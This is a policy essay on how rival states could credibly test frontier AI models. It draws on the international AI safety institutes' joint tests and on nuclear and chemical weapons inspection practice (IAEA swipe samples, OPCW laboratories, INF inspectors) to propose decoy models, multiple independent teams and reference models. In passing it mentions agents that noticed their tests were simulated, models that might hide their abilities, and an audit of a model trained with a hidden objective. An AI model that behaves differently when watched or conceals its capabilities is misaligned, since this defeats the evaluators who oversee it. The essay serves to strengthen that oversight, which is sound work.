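Several governments have linked their testing institutes without waiting for common regulation. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing tests and making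 results comparable.

China is not a member, and it would not be obvious which Chinese body to invite. The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Asia Society reports that US officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. When those researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

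### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. All the members are on fairly good terms, so the tests show how well testers agree under easy conditions.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests about privacy, intellectual property and crime; attempts to trick the model | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking puzzles |
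| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated parts | Singapore for fraud and leaks; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking; France and South Korea ran variations |

In the first test, the institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States. After sharing their code and reading each other's transcripts, the teams traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

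The gap on the reading test was wider and was not due to a mistake. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 for the British team, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the Americans, who had spent more time on their instructions and let the model reason step by step. Under the imagined 30% rule for cyberattacks, a difference of nine points could easily decide the verdict. The three institutes could settle their disagreement about mathematics because they were willing to show each other everything, but rivals might not be willing to do that.

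The second test compared safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. Testing only in English would therefore miss some failures.

The third test used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and data-leak tasks, one agent behaved safely about 46% of the time and the other about 23%. Both people and other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model and the language. In at least seven instances in English, an agent seemed to notice that the situation was simulated,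 so it might have behaved differently in a real one.

In the hacking tests, the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. On about half of the easier benchmark's tasks, the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt at one of those tasks would be poor evidence of whether the model could do it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the members divided the work in three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third test, but the published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the third test. Adan and colleagues found no published test after the third.

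If China joined on Kenya's terms, it could add tasks and check answers in Mandarin, but it would have to trust Singapore or Britain to run the tests properly. It would probably want to run the models itself, which is easy when the weights are published, as they were for most of the models in these tests. Running an unreleased American model would again mean giving a rival access to it.

### MacCarthy's neutral standards body

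In July 2026 Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, proposed that a neutral technical body set common standards for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test American and Chinese models against these standards before release, and models that passed would get a certificate.

MacCarthy thinks that both governments are moving towards banning each other's models and that bans would be expensive. According to an analyst he cites, Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. A certificate could let American companies keep using these models without the government relying on Chinese developers' word that the models are safe.

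To enforce this, the United States would require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if the models had passed the tests. This needs no treaty, because Washington already has this power over companies on its own territory. But MacCarthy calls the tests "specific US safety certifications", and suggests that China might build a similar system or "piggy-back off the US system". Beijing would hardly regard US certification as neutral. He also does not say who would appoint the standards body or authorise the auditors, which a suspicious government would ask first.

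The hosting rule also applies only to models with published weights. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If it does, American hosts will not have copies of those models, and an auditor will need the Chinese developer's permission to test them.

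## Staff, nationality and reciprocity

A tester can be neutral in some of these respects but not others: nationality, pay, workplace and orders. For example, a Swiss engineer on loan from an American developer might test a model in that developer's building on the instructions of an international agency. Her nationality and orders would be neutral, but her salary and workplace would not. A Chinese official deciding whether to believe her findings might give little weight to her nationality.

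Rivals have also inspected each other without a neutral body. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant while Soviet inspectors monitored an American one. Each government trusted its own inspectors because they worked for it. States need a neutral body mainly when neither will admit the other's inspectors.

### What the treaty counts suggest

At a two-day event run by Uppsala University in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied how arms control treaties have staffed their inspections. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms (procedures for checking compliance, such as a type of inspection) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms used party-on-party inspectors. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% used institutional inspectors.

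In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues use the same data and report that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms were party-on-party, as were 53% of the multilateral ones. Institutional inspectors are therefore a minority even in multilateral treaties. But they run 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating by a state. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in adversarial cases. That is plausible, though it rests on only 13 mechanisms.

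Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a hybrid organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. Its institutions would follow the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and its monitoring would borrow from the network that listens for nuclear tests. It would have three layers:

- A global network would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
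- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.
- Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse another.

The trigger is automatic because, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. The monitoring network might reveal a secret training run, but electricity use cannot show whether the resulting model can carry out a cyberattack. Someone would still have to test the model, and the proposal leaves open how to staff the organisation.

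The counts are also a weak guide to design. The case for institutional inspectors comes from treaties with many members, where hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise. An agreement between the United States and China would be bilateral, and bilateral treaties very rarely use institutional inspectors. Frequency alone would therefore favour having the two countries inspect each other over using a neutral body.

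But a common arrangement is not necessarily a good one. The counts cover only what treaties provided for and do not measure whether inspectors caught anyone. They also leave out most of the 128 agreements that the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) says are in its database. Washington and Moscow wrote several of the treaties and could reuse their own rules, so the mechanisms were probably not chosen independently.

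In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose. The US–Soviet START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The same symmetry may explain why the superpowers inspected each other, so mutual inspection may not have caused the strong verification. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on IAEA inspectors, scored 48.82, not far below the US–Soviet treaties.

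The two teams that counted inspectors also disagree about what to do next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and work towards an international body later.

### A state's right to refuse inspectors

An international inspectorate usually cannot send whomever it likes. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires the agency to get a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. If the state objects, then or later, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

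A state may have good reason to suspect an inspector of spying, but the right to refuse inspectors also lets it influence how good they are. In September 2023, Iran used this right to exclude several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said they were among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He condemned the step as unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

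Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion of inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas" (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023). At the time, Iran held enough highly enriched uranium for about three nuclear weapons if enriched further. The Board nevertheless took no action at its November meeting, although the agency and Iran were discussing whether to reinstate the inspectors.

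Working for an international organisation did not protect these inspectors from a quarrel between Iran and four governments. Iran could weaken the inspectorate without expelling all of it, by excluding the people who knew most about enrichment. A state could do the same to an AI testing body by accepting forty testers and refusing the five who best understand how a model might hide its abilities.

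The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), contains rules meant to limit this tactic. States and the head of the organisation nominate inspectors for a standing list, and each state has 30 days to object to any name, with or without a reason. A state can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, an article-by-article analysis, explains that this stops a state from using refusals to delay or prevent an inspection. A state must also accept enough inspectors for the system to work.

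The same treaty bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from every inspection team. According to the analysis, the rule is meant to avoid even the appearance of favouritism. The requesting state may propose an observer, who can be its own national, but the inspected state may refuse that person. In a two-state AI agreement, each rival would in effect be requesting every test of the other's models, so the rule would exclude both nationalities from every team. The rule is untested in practice. An inspection would need a vote of member states, and none has taken place because the treaty has never entered into force.

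### Inspectors from the other side

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 took the opposite approach to nationality. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspection rules in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them, and required that country to pay for the resident teams' stay. The host country had 20 days to reject a proposed inspector. Inspectors could disclose what they learned only with their own government's permission, even after leaving the job.

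The American team went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history, describes how the team could tell the two missiles apart without entering the plant. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans could weigh, measure and scan railcars as they left, and eight times a year they could look inside an open missile canister.

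This arrangement let a hostile inspector check one fact without learning how the Soviet Union built its missiles. There is no equally good outside measurement for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Testers can type requests without seeing the weights, but a refusal would not show that the model could not do the task.

The United States assembled no similar missile, so for reciprocity it opened to Soviet inspectors a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for its banned Pershing II missiles. Although the two countries had equal inspection rights, American inspectors conducted 244 inspections at all sites in the treaty's first year and Soviet inspectors completed 96, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology. Testing under an AI agreement would probably also be lopsided, because a state with five frontier developers would undergo more tests than a state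 with two.

Each side could also retaliate for bad treatment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* says officials repeatedly discussed whether inspectors in Utah and at Votkinsk were treated the same. The American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna, Utah, to check. One of them, Colonel Connell, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", according to a later section of the same chapter. His scepticism was useful to Washington, but a third country might have wanted a less partisan inspector.

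Brazil and Argentina combined the two approaches in ABACC, the joint nuclear agency they founded in 1991. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, but during missions they answer to the agency, not their governments. ABACC's inspections are therefore party-on-party by nationality but institutional by chain of command, a mixture that can be missed by simply counting inspector types. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so outsiders do not have to rely on the two countries' assurances. The two governments had already begun to reconcile in the 1980s, so ABACC faced much less suspicion than a US–Chinese agency would.

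### Three teams for the same test

Suppose 100 people in the world can properly run the earlier imagined test, which sets a threshold of 30% successful cyberattacks for a model from state A. Of these people, 50 are nationals of A, 30 are nationals of its rival B, and 20 come from other countries. A and B could choose a team with no nationals of either state, a mixed team, or mirrored teams, in which B's nationals test A's models and A's nationals test B's.

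**Excluding nationals of both rivals** leaves 20 candidates. If A refuses a third of them, about 13 remain. If the same team must also test B's models, and B independently refuses a third, about 9 remain. The test-ban treaty avoids that second loss because a state's refusal applies only to inspections of that state. But then different teams might test A's and B's models, and even friendly institutes have obtained scores nine points apart for the same model on the same reading test.

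Third-country testers are less likely to leak secrets to B, but one could still sell them or may come from a country allied with B. Nationality is also a crude measure of loyalty. Beijing might see a British or Canadian tester as almost American, and a neutral citizen may have spent years at an American developer. Nuclear laboratories can guard against bias by analysing anonymous samples, but the body could not easily hide whose model it was testing, because a specialist might recognise a leading model from its answers.

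This team's leader can settle disagreements without asking either government, so deadlock is not a serious problem. The team's main weakness is the shortage of experts.

A mixed team can draw on all 100 specialists and lets both governments have someone present during testing. But it also gives B's nationals access to A's model. Reducing their number offers limited protection, because even one engineer could remember a valuable method and take it home. The Americans at Votkinsk worked in pairs. Pairing a national of A with a national of B might stop either from copying files, but it would not stop them from remembering what they saw.

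Mixed teams are also prone to deadlock. Suppose three testers from state A and three from state B work under a chair from a third state, and the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. A's testers say that a fault in the simulated network caused one of the successes, which would lower the result to 5 of 20. B's testers disagree, so the chair has to decide alone. Both governments would expect this and fight over the choice of chair.

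The INF Treaty suggests a partial remedy. An inspector and an escort from the host country both signed each measurement, and each side kept an original of the report. They recorded any ambiguity they could not resolve and could take it to a joint commission. A mixed team could likewise sign the raw record of each attempt, and a rule agreed in advance could determine the verdict from the count. This would work less well for tests in which people must judge whether an answer is dangerous.

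With mirrored teams, B could send its 30 best specialists to test A's models and would believe their findings, but those specialists would also learn the most from the visit. The exchange would be unequal even if it were reciprocal, because the state with the better models has more to lose. Each team could reach a conclusion without debating it with the other side, but the two sides would argue about it afterwards. A could dismiss an unwelcome finding as hostile, then have its own team fail B's next model.

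Of these options, a third-country team seems best for a threshold verdict on a closed model, if the body can find enough people. B could send an observer to watch the team run the test, without access to the model. Specialists from both rivals could still help write software beforehand. When a test needs only typed requests to a finished product, mirrored teams look better, since the visitors would learn little that a paying customer could not.

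### Pay, tenure and loans from developers

A rule that excludes most specialists would make recruitment harder, and it is already hard because industry pays far more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with fewer well-paid private jobs.

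The pay gap is smaller outside the top laboratories. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies offer $150,000 to $273,000 for jobs there that require a doctorate in AI. An international body could probably compete for some of these people, and others might accept lower pay for the sake of the work. It could also pay market rates. Fifty testers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which the American and Chinese governments could afford. It is less clear whether an international organisation could pay its testers several times as much as its director.

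Keeping staff would also be difficult. The OPCW limits staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this already causes a brain drain. Even if everyone stayed for the full term and arrivals were evenly spread, the organisation would lose the longest-serving seventh of its staff each year. But the limit also gives more countries a turn at the jobs and leaves a government less time to cultivate any one inspector.

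In AI, seven years may be too long for a different reason. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a tester's knowledge might be out of date by late in the term. Shorter terms would bring in people with more recent experience but send more people back to the industry, and testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to annoy it. The body could ban staff from joining a developer for a period after they leave, but it might have to pay them during that period.

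Borrowing engineers from developers would quickly bring in current expertise. At Votkinsk, the American team came to include 23employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services Company, who operated and maintained the monitoring facility, while military officers led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. A testing body could divide the work similarly, with borrowed engineers building the simulated networks and permanent staff running the tests and reaching the verdict.

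The contractors at Votkinsk were inspecting a Soviet plant rather than one owned by their employer. An engineer on loan from a frontier developer would have to test either that company's models or a competitor's, and either would be a conflict of interest. The employer might also learn the tests in advance. The White House removed the head of CAISI over a past job at Anthropic, and Beijing would probably be no more tolerant of an American developer's current employee.

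### Singapore and Switzerland as hosts

The body also needs a host country. If it tests models on computers in their home states, the host mainly provides offices, visas and legal protection. If developers have to send their models' weights to the host, the host also needs secure computers, and both rivals have to trust its security.

Singapore has practical advantages. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there, Tencent has expanded its investment, and the country's AI safety institute has helped lead joint tests. But its ability to stay neutral depends partly on the rival states. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. Ang recounts that Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale, claiming jurisdiction because Manus still had a presence in China. Moving to Singapore might not free a Chinese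 developer's model from Beijing's control either.

The United States did something similar in June 2026, when it barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Under such a ban, a team with no Americans could not test the model unless Washington granted an exemption. China can also restrict researchers' travel. An executive in Singapore told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers must inform the government before leaving the country.

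Singapore also wants investment from the AI industry. OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars to the country's AI sector, so the government would have some reason not to embarrass the company. A treaty could give the body's staff immunity from local pressure, but the government would still have this financial interest.

Switzerland's case rests more on its reputation. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 55 written submissions on the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. Contributors often praised the country's neutrality and its experience bringing parties together. Some thought the better argument was "structural credibility", the trust that institutions such as the Swiss financial regulator have earned over time. They have a point, since a testing body needs a host that will leave its staff alone when a powerful government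 complains.

Some contributors also warned that Switzerland lacks production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. It would need such computing before it could run the rival states' closed models on its own soil. The gap would hardly matter if Switzerland housed only the headquarters and the testers travelled to secured sites in the United States and China. But the testers would then depend on the country they were visiting for entry, electricity and working computers.

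## How IAEA and OPCW laboratories make test results credible

A neutral body can use testers that nobody considers neutral, as long as no single laboratory can decide the result. The IAEA and the OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons, both work this way. Each has its own laboratory but also sends samples to national laboratories, including some in rival states and some that belong to armed forces.

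### The path of a swipe sample

IAEA inspectors check enrichment plants partly by looking for dust, because specks of whatever a plant has handled stay on its surfaces even after cleaning. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to 3% to 5% in most reactor fuel and typically around 90% in a bomb. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) dates the method to the 1990s, when inspectors wiped cotton cloths over items from a bombed nuclear facility in Iraq and found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

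A sample now goes through these steps:

1. At the plant, an inspector opens a sealed kit from the clean room at the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, wipes several surfaces and bags the cloths.
2. At Seibersdorf, staff replace the names of the country and the site with a code. They then screen the cloths with gamma rays and X-rays, which identifies the elements present without damaging the sample.
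3. They send coded samples to laboratories in member states, and mix in control samples. The IAEA knows what is on the controls, but the laboratories do not know which samples they are.
4. The laboratories send their measurements back to the IAEA, whose own staff combine them.

Laboratories typically do two kinds of analysis in parallel. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium on a cloth together, while particle analysis measures single grains. Suppose the grains are all the same size, and one in a thousand is 90% enriched while the rest are natural uranium. Bulk analysis would give an enrichment of about 0.8%, which hardly differs from ordinary ore, but particle analysis could find the enriched grain.

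In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 26 qualified laboratories now analyse the two kinds of sample. They belong to the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The agency monitors for delays at each stage from collection to analysis, but its account of the network gives no turnaround time.

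Some of these laboratories have owners that are far from neutral. According to UKNNL (2026), Britain's national nuclear laboratory, the two British members are its own site at Preston and AWE Aldermaston, where Britain makes its nuclear warheads. A weapons laboratory may therefore measure dust from another country's civilian plant.

The codes and controls reduce the risk that a laboratory will falsify results to incriminate a country. The laboratory would have to guess which samples came from that country, and might tamper with a control by mistake. If one sample in ten were a control, a laboratory that falsified 20 results at random would have an 88% chance of falsifying at least one control. The IAEA would also notice if another laboratory's measurements of the same site differed substantially.

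A national laboratory only has to report what is on the cloth. A team of IAEA staff, called a state evaluation group, then compares the measurements with the inspected state's declarations, the inspectors' other findings and sources such as satellite images.

### Enriched uranium in Iran

In 2003, the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in swipe samples from Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant. Iran had told the agency that it had not enriched any uranium. Inspectors then found more particles at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had blocked sampling for months and altered the building in the meantime.

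Iran said the particles had come into the country on imported centrifuge parts. This explanation was plausible but awkward, because Iran had earlier described its enrichment programme as its own work. The swipe samples alone could not show whether the uranium was enriched in Iran or abroad.

Iran had bought its centrifuge parts through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so the IAEA needed parts from Pakistan to check Iran's account. In 2005 Pakistan gave the agency some centrifuge components to swipe for particles. The agency compared the particles with those found in Iran and reported that September that the results, on balance, supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium came from. It still could not explain all the contamination, particularly some of the low-enriched uranium.

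So the most alarming reading of the evidence, that Iran had secretly made highly enriched uranium, was probably wrong. The swipes were still useful because they contradicted what Iran had said about its programme. In October 2003, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. But checking one rival explanation took two years and the help of another government.

Sometimes a state does not explain what inspectors find. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites that it visited in 2019 and 2020, and years later it was still asking Iran how they got there.

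### How the OPCW examines its laboratories

The OPCW relies on national laboratories that it has approved, called designated laboratories. In March 2026 there were 29 in 24 countries, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Russia, China and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. Many of the designated laboratories are military, such as Britain's at Porton Down.

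To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests. Its three most recent marks must be three As or two As and a B. A designated laboratory must normally take a test every year, and if it does badly, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. Four laboratories were under suspension in March, and exactly four had a C or D among their last three marks. They were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so the rule seems to apply even to countries on good terms with most members.

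In the test that ended that month, a South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish laboratory reviewed the answers. Participants had to identify the chemicals and supply enough data to prove each identification. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but scored zero because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. Both Russian laboratories, both Chinese ones, Iran's, Porton Down in Britain and Lawrence Livermore in the United States received full marks (OPCW, 2026). Each of these governments therefore has some evidence that its rivals' chemists are competent.

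The participants met to discuss the draft marks and had two weeks to object. Any laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause before it can enter the next test. Laboratories in the tests get 15 days from opening the samples to reporting, according to a Porton Down scientist cited in Wired-GOV's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

When a real sample leaves the site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. Either the inspectors or the OPCW's own laboratory splits the sample, as *The verification regimes implementation* (2024) explains. The inspected state may keep a portion to run its own analysis if it doubts the result. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not publicly disclose which laboratories worked on which case.

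Inspectors can also return to a site and take more samples to clarify a result. OPCW (2026) reports that after one sample from an undeclared Syrian site tested positive for a chemical warfare agent in 2025, inspectors went back in January 2026 and took four more.

### The control sample in the Salisbury case

In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. On 12 April the OPCW issued a report confirming Britain's identification of the chemical, but it did not say who had made it.

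Two days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland had also found the incapacitating drug BZ in the samples, along with a chemical used to make it. He added that Western countries had possessed BZ, which pointed suspicion away from Russia.

On 18 April the OPCW's Director-General gave member states a different account in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The BZ ingredient, known as 3Q, had been in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two designated laboratories reported finding it, as they were supposed to, and the OPCW's report recorded this. The 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories found no chemical other than the nerve agent. The statement lists only 3Q, not BZ itself, in the control sample, and does not name Spiez.

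If the OPCW is right, the result Lavrov presented as evidence about the crime came from a control sample and showed that the laboratory was working properly. The OPCW's account is much more convincing, because its report had recorded the control result before the argument began. But people outside the member governments had to take this largely on trust. Even the member governments did not get the laboratories' full reports, which the OPCW withholds to protect the laboratories' identities. It has good reason to protect them, since American prosecutors later that year accused Russian military intelligence officers of targeting the Spiez laboratory.

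An organisation could give both governments a sealed description of the controls before the analysis starts. If one government later quoted a control as a finding, the other could open the description and use it to challenge the claim. This would not settle what to do when a state rejects a finding anyway.

### Several teams testing one model

A neutral testing body could also have several teams test the same model. In the earlier example, a model below the threshold has a 6% chance of failing a test of 200 attempts. If three teams each make 200 attempts, and the model fails overall only when at least two teams find it above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 1%.

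One team could do better than that by making all 600 attempts itself, which would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. So separate teams are mainly useful for catching mistakes and bias, which a single team would repeat in every attempt. They can only do this if they work independently, because three teams that use the same faulty simulated network will probably make the same mistake.

The nuclear method of sending samples to several countries does not suit AI models. A laboratory cannot build an enrichment plant from the dust in a stolen swipe sample, but stolen weights are the whole model, and the owner cannot undo a leak. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of letting a model leak, sending copies to four laboratories raises the chance of at least one leak to about 8%.

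The teams would therefore have to come to the model. The IAEA does something like this at Rokkasho in Japan, where it jointly runs a laboratory that analyses nuclear material from the site. Several AI teams could take turns on the same sealed computers, or send their requests through a link that the testing body controls. The body would need to confirm that each team got the same version of the model. If possible, it should also choose the copy itself, as an IAEA inspector chooses which surface to wipe, instead of accepting whatever the developer hands over.

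The Iranian case has a close parallel in AI. A model may do well in a hacking test because its training data included the solutions, a problem AI researchers also call contamination. The score is real, but it does not show that the model could break into an unfamiliar network. Testers can check for contamination by writing new tasks of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score falls. This is easier than the check in the Iranian case, which involved getting centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

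### Decoy models and hidden developers

The AI version of a control sample would be a decoy model, whose abilities the body has already measured. Suppose a decoy succeeds in 45% of its attempts at a simulated attack, and the body gives it to a team without saying what it is. If the team makes 200 attempts under the same conditions, it should report a success rate between 38% and 52% about 95% of the time, so a team that reports 25% has either made a mistake or lied.

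This would be especially useful for testers from a rival state. A team from B that wanted to exaggerate the danger of A's models, or a team from A that wanted to play it down, would risk doing so on a decoy.

Decoys have a weakness that chemical controls do not. A chemist can add a known quantity of a chemical to a sample, but the body knows only what its own testers got the decoy to do. A more skilful team might correctly report a higher score, such as 60%, just as more careful instructions raised the American score in the institutes' joint reading test. If a team reports an unexpectedly high score on a decoy, the body should therefore check the team's records before blaming the team.

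The body could instead plant something in the decoy and see which testers find it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could send requests to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Exercises like this can measure how much access testers need as well as how skilled they are.

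But a decoy only works if the testers cannot recognise it, and that may be hard to arrange. The body could not afford to train its own frontier model. It could retrain a published model, but specialists might recognise the result, so developers might have to lend the body unreleased models.

Hiding the developer of a real model would be harder still. The model may name its developer when asked. Developers can train it not to, but people who use the model every day will still recognise its phrasing. Many Chinese models refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, so a tester could often identify a model's home state with one question.

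The body could hide the model's words and show testers only whether each attack succeeded. That might work for automated tests, but not where people must judge whether an answer about a biological weapon is dangerous. Testers may also be able to guess which model they have, because there are very few frontier models. A laboratory that receives one of 600 swipe samples has little idea where it came from, but a tester who receives a model a month before a well-known company's next release can make a good guess. Hiding the model's identity will therefore probably not be enough to prevent bias, and the body should put more effort into decoys and independent teams.

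### No reference sample for danger

The OPCW's laboratories use reference data to determine whether a chemical is present. The nerve agent used in Salisbury was missing from the OPCW's database in 2018, but the laboratories still identified it, and the Director-General then said his staff would propose adding it. Reference data can't settle whether an AI model is dangerous, because that also depends on how much risk people will accept. If a model takes over a simulated company network in 30% of attempts, someone has to decide whether that rate is too high.

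A reference model could solve part of the problem. The two states would choose an existing model, store it securely and have every team test it alongside each new one. Each team could report whether the new model did better than the reference under the same conditions, so it would matter less if one team's methods always produced lower scores than another's. The rivals would still have to agree on which model to use and how large an improvement over it would be too dangerous.

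The OPCW's proficiency tests look easier to copy than anything else here. American, Chinese and third-country institutes could all test the same published models, some with planted abilities, and submit their evidence to a common examiner. Nobody would have to reveal a secret or sign a treaty. Each government would find out whether the other's testers were competent before deciding whether to rely on them. The joint tests by national institutes already do some of this, but China does not take part and there is no pass mark.

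### Krawec's survey of IAEA methods

Laboratory analysis is only one of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate a state. Krawec (2026) examines 24 of these tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and asks whether each could have an equivalent for AI models or the hardware that runs them. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", but she argues that critics usually reject the comparison because of broad differences between the technologies or institutions, even though some individual tools could still be useful.

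Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news and scientific papers. She describes three tools in detail:

- **A database of public information** is the most feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or developer.
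- **Voluntary reports** are moderately feasible. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add more about audits, incidents and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave.
- **Inventories of hardware** are the least feasible. Developers or data centre operators would list their chips and other equipment in confidence, but this needs a central authority that can demand the lists.

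These ratings are Krawec's judgement and mostly follow how much permission each tool needs, so the easiest tool to build would also reveal the least about a model still in the laboratory. None of the three tools measures what a model can do. Krawec also writes that verification only really works where there are formal benchmarks, and that AI has no formal standards for it yet.

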